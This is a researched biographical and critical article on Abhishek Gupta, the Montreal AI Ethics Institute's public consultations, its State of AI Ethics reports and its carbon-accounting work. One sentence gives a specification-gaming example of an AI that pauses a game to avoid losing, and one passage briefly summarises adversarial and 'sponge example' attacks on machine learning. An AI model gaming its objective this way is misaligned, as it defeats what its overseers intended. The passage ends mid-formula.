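# Abhishek Gupta and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's State of AI Ethics Reports

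## Who was Abhishek Gupta, and what was the Montreal AI Ethics Institute set up to do?

Abhishek Gupta (1992–2024) was a machine learning engineer who worked on the social effects of artificial intelligence. In 2018 he and Renjie Butalid founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI), a non-profit that teaches the public about AI and conveys the public's views to governments. The institute also publishes the State of AI Ethics reports, most recently Butalid and Wright's *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 8)* (2026).

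Gupta graduated from McGill University in 2015 with a degree in computer science and became a software engineer at Ericsson, the telecoms company. He then joined Microsoft as a machine learning engineer, in a division that handled hard technical problems for the company's biggest customers, and sat on that division's responsible AI board. His last employer was Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which says he worked with its chief AI ethics officer to advise clients. He also chaired the working group behind a carbon standard for software. He was still working at BCG and leading the institute when he died on 30 September 2024, according to the institute's *In Memoriam* (2024).

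AI ethics is the study of how AI systems affect people and society, including through unfairness, loss of privacy and exclusion. Responsible AI means the methods an organisation uses to try to make its AI systems fair, safe, secure and accountable, and it describes most of what Gupta did for a living. AI safety is work on preventing AI systems, including very capable future ones, from causing serious harm. In *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals*, Snyder Caron and Gupta (2020) gave an example of a safety problem in which a system told not to lose a game may learn to pause it just before losing, which follows the instruction but defeats its purpose.

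The institute grew out of a series of evening discussions. In 2017 Gupta was building a start-up that used machine learning to predict how mental health treatment would turn out, and the United Nations invited him to its AI for Good summit. He told Akif (2019), in *Exploring the ethical implications of AI*, a profile for McGill's alumni magazine, that what he heard there persuaded him one start-up could make only a small difference. He also worried that the important debates about AI were happening in private, and that the public events were mostly lectures.

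Gupta started the Montreal AI Ethics Meetup, which was free and open to anyone. Participants did assigned reading beforehand, split into small groups, and then reconvened to share their conclusions. In one session, the small groups had 50 minutes, followed by 30 minutes for their summaries. The group is listed on the events site Meetup as Montreal AI Governance, Ethics & Safety. By March 2019, the meetups had drawn more than 1,400 participants, including schoolteachers, students and doctoral researchers in AI.

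Butalid was then working at McGill's centre for entrepreneurship. He and Gupta launched the institute in May 2018. Butalid recalled in the institute's *The State of AI Ethics* that policymakers and technologists dominated the discussion of AI governance at the time, and that the people whose lives AI would shape had no part in it.

### The case for civic competence

Gupta wanted the meetups to build what he called civic competence. He defined it, in *Why civic competence in AI ethics is needed in 2021* (2021), as the ability of people from all walks of life to take a meaningful part in discussing a subject. For him, this required understanding the basic issues, knowing what others had already tried, and bringing realistic ideas about what to do next.

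Gupta argued that informed outsiders should help to shape AI rules, even though governments, companies and universities already employ experts to do it. His first reason was that each of these bodies has its own agenda, and blind spots that come from its funding and make-up. A large number of outsiders can act as a counterweight, because at least one of them is likely to see what a small group with similar backgrounds has missed.

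He also thought that no single instrument could capture the variety of people's languages, cultures and abilities, so it was better to ask a crowd. He acknowledged the usual objection that crowds produce a lot of poor suggestions, but said that in his experience, workshop participants from the public had come up with brilliant ideas that groups of experts had not. The op-ed gives no example of such an idea, although this part of his argument depends on it.

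His remaining reason concerned harm, and it seems the strongest. AI has so many uses that nobody can monitor them all. Members of the public who know the common patterns of harm can notice when something goes wrong near them and report it to a journalist or a researcher. That argument holds even if crowds are no better than experts at drafting rules.

To teach participants the issues they would need to know before contributing, the institute published *The AI Ethics Brief* (the Brief), an email newsletter, and research summaries that Gupta and others wrote for the Brief and the institute's website. A 2023 issue, *AI Ethics Brief #125*, has short summaries of academic papers with links to longer summaries, an answer to a reader's question, and an entry from a plain-language dictionary of AI terms. It divides news stories into what happened, why it matters, and what is implied but not stated.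 The newsletter and summaries were free to read.

The Brief had more than 15,000 subscribers around September 2025, according to the institute's *About* page, roughly ten times the number of people who had come to the meetups by early 2019. It is less certain that these subscribers were the people Gupta had in mind. The institute's obituary described the Brief as a household name among researchers, policymakers and technology leaders, most of whom already take part in discussions about AI ethics.

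### From a public meetup to the European Commission

The institute also used its meetups to write advice to governments, as it did for the European Commission in 2020. The Commission had published a white paper, a document that sets out policy options ahead of a law, on how the EU should promote and regulate AI. It asked for comments through a questionnaire of fifteen questions, with boxes to tick and very little space to write. The institute held public meetups on the paper on 27 May and 3 June 2020. Staff then filled in the questionnaire, using their own analysis and participants' comments, and explained their answers in a long attachment, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's response (2020).

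Question nine asked whether the EU needed further rules on remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, in public places. Participants discussed pandemic contact-tracing apps and who would set the limits on emergency data collection, and they had very little faith that governments and big technology companies would delete the data afterwards. One participant asked for a good reason *not* to regulate facial recognition, which puts the burden of proof on those who oppose rules. Staff wrote that they agreed, and they chose the option to halt all use of such systems in public spaces until an EU guideline or law is in place.

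This is a very direct link from a member of the public to a policy paper, but the resulting response was muddled. The institute called for a ban on facial recognition in its opening list of recommendations, and under question six it defended a ban by citing IBM's very recent decision to stop developing the technology. But under question nine, staff did not tick the box for never allowing biometric identification in public spaces. A halt until rules exist is a much weaker demand than a ban, and an official reading the response could not have been sure which one the institute wanted.

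The official also could not have known how many people had contributed to it. The institute gave no attendance figures and marked which ideas had come from the public only for question nine. It had been more careful three months earlier in its submission to Canada's privacy commissioner. Snyder Caron and Gupta put the public's comments in a separate schedule, credited it to "Montrealers", and reported 73 registrants for two workshops in February 2020.

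Participants in Montreal discussed a "right to negotiate", under which a person affected by an automated decision would learn the reasons and factors behind it, and could then argue that a factor was wrong or supply new data. In June the institute recommended the same right to the Commission. It is unclear from the workshop notes whether a participant or the institute's own staff first raised the idea.

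The institute disagreed with the Commission's basic design, which would have limited compulsory requirements to high-risk uses of AI. It wanted similar requirements for medium- and low-risk systems, and cited Google's photo-labelling software, which seemed harmless but labelled a picture of a Black man and woman as gorillas. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, still puts most of its duties on high-risk systems. It is unclear whether the institute's response influenced the Commission on this or on facial recognition.

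The institute also commented on Scotland's AI strategy and advised the Australian Human Rights Commission and the World Economic Forum on responsible innovation. It produced *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) after workshops with the non-profit Partnership on AI, and *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) for the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

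### What the group gave to the Montreal Declaration

Gupta's supporters make their largest claim for his influence about an earlier document, the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence. This set of ethical principles began at the Université de Montréal, with a first draft in November 2017 and a final version in December 2018. Two biographies, *Abhishek Gupta* (2021) from the Council of Canadian Academies (CCA) and *Abhishek Gupta* from IVADO, a Montreal AI research consortium, credit his consultation group with "significant contributions" to it. The sentences around the phrase are nearly identical, so these are probably not independent claims.

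The group held sessions on the values in the draft Declaration. The organisers then announced on Meetup a further session to go through the whole document and merge the comments from four earlier ones into a single submission to the public consultation. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who co-directed the Declaration, told Akif that Gupta had organised seven meetings "in no time" to review each of the seven draft principles, and that the institute had then prepared a "substantive report". Dilhac remembered more meetings than the notice mentioned, perhaps because more sessions followed it.

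The Declaration's own documents offer weaker support. The organisers' list of *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* has about two dozen entries, from library cafés to a workshop in Paris, and none of them is one of Gupta's meetups. A list of events would be unlikely to mention a written submission, however. The organisers also list the institute on their page of *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration*, with Gupta as the signatory, but signing the finished text doesn't show a role in writing it.

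Dilhac told a parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that a working group from several universities and disciplines was behind the Declaration. According to the Montréal Declaration team's website, experts proposed seven values, and three months of consultations in 15 public spaces, with more than 500 people, then informed the final text of ten principles.

The biographies are right that the group took part, and it did so early and in an organised way. Dilhac, a leader of the project, valued the work, but Akif describes him as one of Gupta's biggest supporters. "Significant" is a fair description of the group's effort, but its effect on the text is unproven, because none of these pages links a principle or a change of wording to the group's submission.

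### Who is missing from AI ethics bodies

By 2020 declarations of this kind were multiplying. Gupta and Victoria Heath, a researcher at the institute, argued that too many of the people writing them came from the same few places. They made the argument in *AI ethics groups are repeating one of society's classic mistakes*, an opinion piece for *MIT Technology Review* (Gupta and Heath, 2020).

Gupta and Heath start from the claim that the meanings of "fairness", "privacy" and "bias", and the risks of AI, differ from place to place. A body whose members come from North America and north-western Europe will therefore write its own region's understanding into standards that it calls global. Elsewhere, those standards will be useless at best and harmful at worst. As an example of harm, they pointed to Myanmar, where Facebook was slow to act in 2018 on misinformation that led to human rights abuses.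 An assessment that Facebook paid for attributed this partly to content rules that did not fit the country's political and social conditions.

They criticised two groups by name. The expert group for Unicef's AI for Children project had no members from the regions with the most children and young adults, including Africa, the Middle East and Asia. The Global AI Ethics Consortium had no founding members from universities or research centres in Africa, the Middle East or Latin America. Gupta and Heath thought suitable experts existed in all these regions and that the organisations were not trying very hard to find them.

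The diagnosis is persuasive, though the Myanmar case concerns one company's rules, and Gupta and Heath did not show that a more varied ethics board would have changed them. Their remedy is harder to assess. They offered the institute's online meetups, open to "anyone with an internet connection or phone", as a different approach, and mentioned a professor in Macau and a student in Mumbai who had joined. Two participants are a weak illustration compared with the membership counts that Gupta and Heath applied to everyone else. Gupta said the institute's events had been largely in person in Montreal until the pandemic, so its international reach was only months old when the article appeared.

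It has since grown, and the 2026 State of AI Ethics report has 91 contributors "from across the globe", according to AIhub's *State of AI Ethics 2026 report released* (2026). That total does not show how many of them live in the regions that Gupta and Heath had found missing, and writing a chapter for a report is not the same as having a seat on a body that sets the rules.

A more basic worry is that consultation can be token: an organiser invites comments, advertises the fact, and carries on as before. Canadian civil society groups recently set up their own People's Consultation on AI because they found the federal government's consultation rushed and weighted towards industry, according to Participedia, a database of public participation projects. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, called the government's version "a thin veneer for manufacturing consent" in a statement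 published by the civil liberties group BCCLA (2026).

Gupta's institute was in a better position than a government here because it had no decision of its own to justify. But it was not entirely disinterested. In the response to the Commission, staff recommended a certificate they had designed for AI systems, and they chose which of the participants' remarks to include.

In the same response, the institute warned about "token humans", people whom a company appoints to watch over an AI system they don't understand, and proposed appointing only people who do. Building civic competence is much the same remedy applied to the public. It probably helps, since officials will find it harder to dismiss people who know the subject, but it gave the participants of May and June 2020 no way to make the Commission answer them.

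## What is in the State of AI Ethics reports, and how have they changed?

The State of AI Ethics reports are free surveys of the field, with eight volumes so far. Gupta's team published the first six between June 2020 and February 2022. These were mostly digests in which staff summarised other people's research and journalism. After Gupta's death, Butalid revived the series in November 2025 as an annual collection of essays whose main theme is power over AI.

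### How Gupta's team made a volume

Staff at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute picked recent papers and news stories, summarised them, sorted them by theme and added comments. In Volume 2, from October 2020, the institute told readers that the text mixed summary with the staff's insights. Each piece has a link to its source under the title, so readers can check the source to tell the two apart.

Each themed chapter has opening remarks, a "Go Deep" section of longer summaries, mostly of research, and a "Go Wide" section of short summaries of articles, mostly from the press. Volume 2 has nine such chapters, with about 35 longer pieces and 50 short ones in roughly 155 pages.

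Gupta wrote the introduction to that volume and the opening remarks for five chapters, on bias, disinformation, privacy, risk, and a miscellaneous chapter called "Outside the Boxes". Outside experts wrote the opening remarks for the other four. They included Rumman Chowdhury, who led responsible AI work at the consultancy Accenture, and Thomas Kochan, a professor of management at MIT.

The table of contents of Volume 3, from January 2021, lists who wrote each summary. Gupta wrote at least five of the research summaries and at least 40 of the news summaries, as well as a founder's note and the opening remarks on risk and security. Colleagues such as Alexandrine Royer, Falaah Arif Khan and Victoria Heath wrote many of the other research summaries. Six months later, Gupta was still summarising the news, for the chapter on creativity in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics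 Report, Volume 5* (2021).

### The first six volumes

The themes below come from the contents of Volume 2 and from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's web page *The State of AI Ethics Report* (2022), which the institute has since extended to cover all eight volumes.

| Volume | Date | Main themes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2020 | Agency and responsibility, security and risk, disinformation, jobs, bias, law and governance, humans and AI |
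| 2 | October 2020 | AI and society, bias, disinformation, humans and AI, labour, privacy, risk, the future of AI ethics |
| 3 | January 2021 | Algorithmic injustice, discrimination, ethical AI, labour, misinformation, privacy, risk and security, social media |
| 4 | April 2021 | Ethical AI, fairness and justice, humans and technology, privacy |
| 5 | July 2021 | Creativity, environment, geopolitics |
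| 6 | February 2022 | The AI ecosystem, privacy, bias, social media, design and governance, laws and regulations, trends |

Volume 1 set the pattern by covering the developments that had caught the staff's attention between March and June 2020. In the introduction to Volume 2, Gupta complained that misuse of technology was speeding up while work on solutions had been "glacial", because people kept rediscovering problems they already knew well. He took hope from a growing demand for solutions, and told readers that being unable to fix everything at once was no reason not to try.

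Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, made the same complaint more concretely in the foreword. Gal counted more than 180 sets of AI ethics principles, most of them repetitive, and said that organisations had written policies around them without knowing what to do next. Gal praised the Montreal AI Ethics Institute for asking what people were actually doing. The institute's staff also summarised Brent Mittelstadt's paper *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* and included their colleague Ryan Khurana's op-ed "Virtues Not Principles".

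The main contents of Volume 3 open with a 20-page essay, "The Abuse and Misogynoir Playbook", rather than a digest. Misogynoir is prejudice aimed at Black women. Katlyn Turner, Danielle Wood and Catherine D'Ignazio, all at MIT, wrote about Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher who had lost her job at Google the month before. (Google said she had resigned.) They argued that Google had fired Gebru, discredited and dismissed her, and tried to silence her, and that these actions followed an old "playbook", which they traced from history to the present.

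If they are right, the episode shows that companies can remove the people best placed to find ethical problems for finding them. But a historical pattern can't establish by itself why Google's managers acted as they did. That would take evidence about the particular decision. The essay is still the most pointed piece in the contents of the early volumes, and its first heading names a large company.

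The next two volumes also led with long original pieces. In Volume 4, Edward Higgs, a historian at the University of Essex, wrote about the unscientific history of facial analysis and warned that AI might be repeating some of its mistakes at scale. This is a stronger objection than the familiar one that face-reading software makes errors, because measuring faces more accurately won't help if there was never a sound link between a person's face and their character.

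For Volume 5, Michael Lipset and four co-authors contributed "The Critical Race Quantum Computer", an essay on how people think about race and technology. Staff added a section that readers had been asking for, on gaps the staff had noticed in coverage of the field. The creativity chapter summarizes research on music, artistic performance and copyright in fashion, and an experiment in which people could not tell AI-generated poetry from poetry by humans.

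The other two main themes of Volume 5, the environment and geopolitics, had been marginal in earlier volumes. In October 2020, staff had put a paper on reporting the energy use and carbon emissions of machine learning in the miscellaneous section, "Outside the Boxes". Nine months later the environment had its own chapter, while Gupta was working on carbon accounting for software. In Volume 2, an article on what the world could learn from China's approach to AI had been one of ten news items in the chapter on the future of the field. Both subjects are prominent in the volumes that followed Gupta's death.

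Volume 6 is nearly 300 pages long, almost twice the length of Volume 2, and has separate chapters on governance and on law. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute presented it as a way to save readers hundreds of hours, but conceded that it was far from exhaustive. It came out seven months after Volume 5, whereas earlier volumes had come out three or four months apart. Summarizing the whole field every quarter had probably become too much for a small staff.

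### The return, with essays in place of digests

No further volume appeared for three years and nine months, during which ChatGPT came out and Gupta died. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute announced the series' return in *The AI Ethics Brief #172* (2025). Staff had reviewed more than 800 pieces on the institute's website and concluded that people working in different places had useful knowledge that they rarely shared. They asked readers for case studies, including "quiet failures" that had never made headlines.

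Volume 7, *AI at the Crossroads*, followed on 4 November 2025. It has 17 chapters and 48 essays by 58 contributors, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's press release. Its editors, Butalid, Connor Wright and Ismael Kherroubi Garcia, dedicated it to Gupta.

Butalid's foreword to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics, Volume 7* (2025) is an argument about power. He wrote that governments hold 30-day consultations in which civil society groups must volunteer their expertise, while companies send policy teams with lobbying budgets. He cited a study that ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries for AI literacy, and called this a "democratic deficit" because people who don't understand AI cannot take part in decisions about it. He also gave Gupta's idea of civic competence a more political meaning, which includes knowing when a policy process is under way and how to be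 heard in it.

He said three models of participation already work: municipal experiments in AI governance, data cooperatives, and Indigenous frameworks for control over data. The foreword gives no evidence for this, which is a serious omission in a volume meant to show what works, though other essays may provide some.

Marianna Ganapini, a philosopher at the institute, tried to show that companies have their own reasons to care about ethics. She described a "capability-erosion feedback loop", in which using AI weakens the human abilities that keep AI valuable. In her clearest example, employees and students hand their thinking over to AI systems, get worse at judging the output, miss more of its errors, and become even more dependent. She wanted companies to ask which human abilities a system will expand, and to buy systems that improve their workers' skills.

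The mechanism is plausible, but I doubt it gives companies the motive she needs.

A firm that automates a task keeps the savings, while its former workers and other employers bear much of the cost of lost skills.

Jimmy Huang, of the institute and McGill University, argued that regional blocs were responding to the rival US and Chinese AI action plans of July 2025 by hedging, or keeping ties with both powers to avoid depending on either. In the Gulf, Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42, while a Saudi fund had joined a $400 million funding round for the Chinese firm Zhipu AI. In Africa, Kenya had joined a US-launched network of AI safety institutes, while Egypt hosted a Huawei summit.

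These examples support a narrower claim than Huang's. Kenya and Egypt made different choices, but that does not mean the African Union was hedging, and Huang noted that the Union had not officially responded to the plans. Several of his examples, including the Saudi investment of May 2024, came before July 2025. They show that countries were already dealing with both sides, but they cannot be reactions to the plans.

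Volume 8, *Power, Fracture, Resistance*, came out on 10 November 2026 with 62 contributions from 91 people. The editors had set out its argument in May in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's call for contributors, *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 8 (2026)* (2026). They wrote that people accept AI because it saves effort, but can also lose the habit of deliberating and the ability to understand how institutions reach decisions. They saw a danger in "ordinariness", a kind of delegation so useful that nobody notices its terms any more.

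This is a change from 2020. Most of the early chapters concern systems that discriminate, mislead or leak data, problems that a better system might reduce. The worry about delegation in Volume 8 applies even to systems that work well, and perhaps most of all to them. It is also harder to test, because the editors did not explain how to tell harmful delegation from ordinary delegation, such as trusting a calculator.

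The opening chapter includes the essays "What Holds: Building a Shared Evidence Base" and "What Resistance Looks Like Now". AIhub lists later chapters on workers bargaining over AI, communities near data centres, military AI, and chatbots that simulate care. Butalid told AIhub that the question was whether the people affected by decisions have "meaningful authority to challenge" them. Butalid and Wright list contributors including two people from a film workers' union, one from the Canadian Teachers' Federation, academics, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador.

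The demand to move from principles to practice persisted, but its meaning changed. In 2020, Gupta wanted people to start working on solutions. In 2025, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute blamed slow progress on missing infrastructure, institutional inertia, unclear mandates and bad incentives, and said that a lack of intent was rarely the cause. Butalid was harsher on institutions in his foreword that November, where he described consultations designed to look participatory while shutting people out. By May 2026, the editors were concerned that existing practice might not last. Their draft outline for Volume 8 has a chapter called "From Principles to Practice — The 2026 Update", about ethics offices closing and companies that had turned ethics into paperwork.

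### How much room safety and long-term risk get

The early volumes cover AI safety mainly as a matter of security. In Volume 2, the chapter on risk takes up ten of about 155 pages, compared with 23 for disinformation. Its two research summaries describe attacks on machine learning systems. In one kind of attack, someone alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. In the other, someone gives a model "sponge examples", inputs that make it use far more energy and time than usual.

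The closest that chapter comes to long-term risk is a summary, about a page long, of an article by Roman Yampolskiy on the unpredictability of AI. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist known for arguing that people may be unable to control superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, a paper in another chapter, is about chess rather than long-term risk.

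Volume 3 has a chapter on risk and security, in which Erick Galinkin summarised research on neural networks that unintentionally memorise their training data. Gupta summarised *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, Will Hunt's paper on AI safety in aviation. No main theme in Volumes 4 to 6 has "safety" or "risk" in its name, though discussions of safety could appear under other headings. Contributors to Volume 4 included Alexa Hagerty, an anthropologist at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Connor Leahy of EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models.

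The revived series discusses safety as a question about institutions. In his Volume 7 essay, Huang notes that the US government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and tasked it with securing American dominance of international standards. He took the new name as a sign that AI governance had become a tool of geopolitical competition.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute went further in its draft outline for Volume 8, proposing an essay called "What Happened to AI Safety?" about what follows when governments and companies defund safety institutes or redirect them toward political and commercial ends. None of the published chapter titles mentions safety, although there are chapters on military AI and on agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions on a user's behalf. Even the proposed essay was about the fate of safety organisations rather than how dangerous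 very capable systems might be. The editors chose to give that question little space, which does not by itself reveal Gupta's own view.

### How far the reports work as evidence

It is hard to tell from the series what mattered in AI ethics in a given year, mainly because of how items were selected. Gupta described Volume 2 as his team's attempt at "curating what we found to be the most insightful", and the introduction contains no rule for what to include. At least 11 of the volume's 51 news summaries come from one magazine, *Wired*. A subject may fill many pages because it was important, or only because *Wired* covered it well that summer.

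Contributors to the revived volumes instead answer an open call or come through the editors' contacts, so the essays over-represent people who already read the Brief or know the institute. AI Policy Corner, a regular column that the institute runs with a lab at Purdue University, has a more systematic method. Students analyse policy documents from a database according to a fixed codebook, and two researchers check each entry. An essay in Volume 7 describes this procedure, which does not apply to the rest of the volume.

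The coverage is also mostly Western, as the people behind the reports have said. Gal called the early volumes "mostly Western-focused and facing", and Gupta wrote in the same volume that both the problems people discussed and the solutions they offered centred on the West. Volume 3 was somewhat broader, with summaries of Abeba Birhane's *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* and of research on gig work in Africa and AI ethics in East Asia.

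By 2026 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute had contributors across Africa, Asia, Europe, the Pacific and the Americas, but they were clearly still concentrated in Canada. More than a third of the 91 people in Butalid and Wright's list give a Canadian affiliation, while three list a South African university and two a Brazilian institution. Affiliation is only a rough guide to where someone comes from.

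Money raises a separate doubt. Volume 3's supporters were BCG Gamma, the data science arm of Boston Consulting Group, and Borealis AI, the Royal Bank of Canada's research lab. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute printed their logos on a separate page without listing any sums. Two BCG staff also wrote for the volume, including Steven Mills, the firm's chief AI ethics officer. Kathryn Hume, the interim head of Borealis AI, wrote the opening remarks on discrimination. A bank has an obvious stake in how people think about algorithmic discrimination because banks use algorithms to decide who gets a loan.

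Gupta later joined BCG, but nothing in the volume shows that the firm shaped its contents or that the sponsorship led to his job. The attack on Google shows that the institute was willing to offend a powerful company, though Google was not paying for the report. There was a smaller conflict of interest with Microsoft, which employed Gupta at the time of Volume 2. Three months later, in Volume 3, he summarised a Microsoft blog post about the company's efforts against disinformation. The institute disclosed the sponsors and Gupta's job, so a careful reader could take them into account.

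The revived series relies partly on paying subscribers, whom the editors thank in Volume 8. For Volume 7, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also offered companies the chance to sponsor the report or collaborate on case studies. Collaboration is riskier than sponsorship because the institute had asked readers for accounts of failures, and a company that helps write its own case study has little reason to include them.

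The editors have never claimed that the reports are complete. Gupta said Volume 2 was not comprehensive "by any means", and Butalid wrote in Volume 7 that regions remained underrepresented and that the book was "*a* state of AI ethics, from where we sit". For Volume 8, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2026) added that the views were the contributors' own. These caveats are a fair reply to anyone who expected a scientific survey, but they are harder to reconcile with the institute's description of the series as a historical record of "where we actually stood on AI". A record of where everyone stood would need many more perspectives than one institute in Montreal can offer.

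## How did Gupta want ethics and carbon accounting built into engineering work?

Gupta wanted engineers to handle ethical problems and carbon emissions as they already handle software faults, by recording and measuring them, fixing the worst first, and telling other teams what worked. His most detailed plan for ethics is in a submission the Montreal AI Ethics Institute sent to the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in January 2021. For carbon, he first proposed a certificate for AI systems and then helped write a formula that became an international standard.

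### A plan for US government agencies

In July 2020 the commission published its "Key Considerations", a list of recommended practices for agencies that build or use AI. The institute discussed the list at a public workshop that September, and Gupta's team then wrote *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* in response.

The team thought that engineers avoid responsible AI because it makes it harder to deliver their work on time. They also thought that engineers lack the backing to act on their concerns and that the guidance they receive is too abstract, much as Danit Gal had complained in Volume 2. This is plausible, though the evidence about engineers' frustrations came from what staff called "anecdotal observations".

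The main proposals were an exchange of lessons between teams, three working rules, a grid for ranking problems, and guidance released in stages. Staff wanted each agency to name the people in charge, set aside a compulsory budget line for responsible AI, and gradually include it in employees' evaluations.

Staff explained the exchange using the example of bias in language software. Several agencies might be building language tools at once, and one might already know a technique that reduces bias. Its engineers would fill in a standard template with what they had tried, what worked and what failed, and tag it by industry and type of machine learning. A team starting a similar project could subscribe to those tags and contact colleagues who had volunteered to help. If nobody at the agency had experience of the harm in question, the agency would consult outsiders who did.

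The team would then have to decide how urgent the bias was. Gupta and his colleagues borrowed a grid from cybersecurity for this, with a problem's likelihood on one axis and its severity on the other. They did not place the language model on the grid, but a biased model that screens benefit claims would presumably rank above one that suggests wording for internal emails. Teams would gradually be able to estimate likelihood from the exchange's records instead of guessing.

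The grid's results depend on whose losses count as severe. Staff wrote that managers could use it to find the highest risks "to the success of the product". A bias that badly harms a few people who are not customers might pose almost no risk to the product, so a manager who followed that wording could leave it until last.

Staff wanted to judge the whole effort partly by speed. Engineers who keep online services running track "mean time to recovery", the average time they take to restore a service after a failure. In the language-model example, an agency would measure how long it took to put a corrected model into use, update the customers who relied on it, and send them new guidance. This rewards a quick response once someone has reported the bias, but it reveals little about bias that nobody has noticed. A team that never looks for problems could have an excellent record.

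The three working rules come from DevOps, a way of organising software work in which the people who write code and the people who run it share responsibility. In Gupta's version, teams should hold each other accountable for the whole system, give fast, visible and accurate feedback, and keep learning. The routines that go with these rules are more useful than the rules themselves, which hardly anyone would object to. Teams would hold a "pre-mortem" before a project to imagine how it might go badly wrong, and a post-mortem afterwards to see whether the rules had helped.

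The template would open new questions as the project advanced, which spreads out the work and lets engineers form habits. Staff acknowledged that if every developer has to choose among all the available tools for reducing bias, many will choose badly or give up. They also recognized that if head office chooses for them, it may overlook something unusual about a project that only its developers know. The submission leaves that balance to design researchers and user feedback.

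Staff reported no trials of these proposals and conceded that it would be hard to tell whether the rules or the grid had caused an improvement. Templates can also turn ethics into paperwork, as the institute later warned, because an engineer can fill in a form about bias without changing the model.

### Did the commission adopt any of it?

The commission delivered its final report on 1 March 2021, less than seven weeks after the institute's submission. That August, Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) published the revised list separately as *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, had led the commission's work on ethics.

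The revised list has much in common with the submission. Horvitz and colleagues wanted each national security agency to appoint a full-time responsible AI lead, who would also share good practice with other agencies. They recommended DevSecOps, a version of DevOps that includes security, and teaching operators what error rates mean. Like Gupta's team, they warned against automation bias, the habit of trusting a computer's answer without checking it. But they did not include the grid, the staged templates or a recovery time for ethical faults.

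There is no proof that Horvitz and colleagues took anything from the institute's submission. They do not mention the institute, and the three people they thank for feedback have no stated connection to it. They also consulted unnamed people from civil society, so the submission may have reached them. Some of the overlap predates the submission, since Gupta's team had credited the 2020 list with covering staff training, outside audits and record-keeping. The rest could easily come from ideas common in the software industry.

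Horvitz and colleagues also point out that improving a model on one measure of fairness can make it worse on another, so someone has to decide which matters more. This makes recovery time harder to use. A website has recovered when it is back online, but a biased language model has no such obvious end point, so two agencies could count it as recovered at very different stages.

### SECure, a certificate for AI systems

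Gupta had already tried to put carbon and social effects into a form that engineers and customers could use. *SECure* (Gupta, Lanteigne and Kingsley, 2020) proposed a four-part framework that includes a certificate modelled on LEED, the label for green buildings.

Compute-efficient learning means getting a similar result from less computation, for example by storing a model's numbers at lower precision. Gupta and colleagues wanted one standard figure for comparing systems across different hardware and software, but they were still experimenting with the formula. Researchers disagreed on what to count, with some estimating carbon from electricity use and others preferring to count a model's arithmetic operations.

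They expected a social benefit too. If a laptop were enough to do serious research, students and people outside rich universities could take part.

Federated learning trains a model on people's devices without collecting their data in a central store. SECure includes it mainly for privacy. Gupta and colleagues thought it might also reduce emissions where the local electricity is clean, but they acknowledged that a large data centre could be more efficient and that the idea still needed testing. They did not specify how the certificate would score federated learning.

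Data sovereignty gives people control over who uses their data, for what and for how long, including the right to withdraw consent. Gupta and colleagues also wanted it to cover Indigenous communities' rules about where data may be kept. They left the scoring to later research. Withdrawal is especially difficult because a trained model retains traces of the data, and removing them usually means retraining it. Retraining uses energy, so a company that respected withdrawals could get a worse carbon score. The paper does not address this conflict.

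SECure's most practical proposals concern its certificate. Companies often advertise a certification mark without disclosing which parts of a system the assessor examined, so the SECure certificate would list them. It would expire quickly because AI systems change, and automated checks would keep it affordable for small firms. Gupta and colleagues planned surveys to learn what customers and engineers wanted from it.

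They also planned software that would show developers the environmental cost of each task as they worked. Their example was converting data from JSON, a compact format that programmers use, into a spreadsheet format, which increased the file size from about 250 megabytes to more than 500. They gave no figure for the carbon involved in this unnoticed waste.

The paper's biggest gap is that it has no method for combining the parts. It sets no weights or minimum scores to determine whether a system that uses very little energy but treats people's data badly would pass. A year later Gupta wrote that no certificate yet existed for the environmental impact of software, so SECure had evidently not become a working scheme.

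### Carbon as a design requirement

He made that remark in *The Imperative for Sustainable AI Systems*, a 2021 essay that won the first essay prize from The Gradient, the online magazine that published it. Gupta mainly argued that developers should treat carbon as a core requirement, alongside what a system has to do and what the business needs from it. He argued that this would also make AI fairer.

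Gupta argued that large models are unfair because only organisations with a lot of money and data can train them. Those organisations then build better products, attract more users and collect more data, which helps them train the next model. Smaller models would emit less carbon and let poorer firms and laboratories compete. He cited research on a speech recognition system in which half of the carbon emitted in training came from lowering the word error rate by the last 0.3.

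The argument works for small models but not for all his recommendations. He also wanted developers to run jobs where and when electricity is clean, and noted that the dirtiest US regions could emit 30 times as much carbon per unit of energy as the cleanest Canadian ones. Moving a huge training job to Quebec would cut its emissions, but the same rich company would still own the model.

Gupta told engineers to start by installing free tools that record a program's energy use. He also suggested that conferences encourage authors to report the carbon emissions from their research. Such figures have limited use if everyone calculates them differently, and by then he was working on a common method.

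### How Software Carbon Intensity works

Gupta co-chaired the standards group of the Green Software Foundation, an industry non-profit, from its formation in 2021 until he died. The other original co-chair was Henry Richardson of WattTime, which analyses emissions from electricity grids. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* gives the group's formula, which in full is:

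**SCI = ((E × I) + M) per R**

- **E** is the energy that the software uses, in kilowatt-hours. It includes energy for hardware that the software has reserved but is not using.
- **I** is the carbon intensity of the local electricity, in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour.
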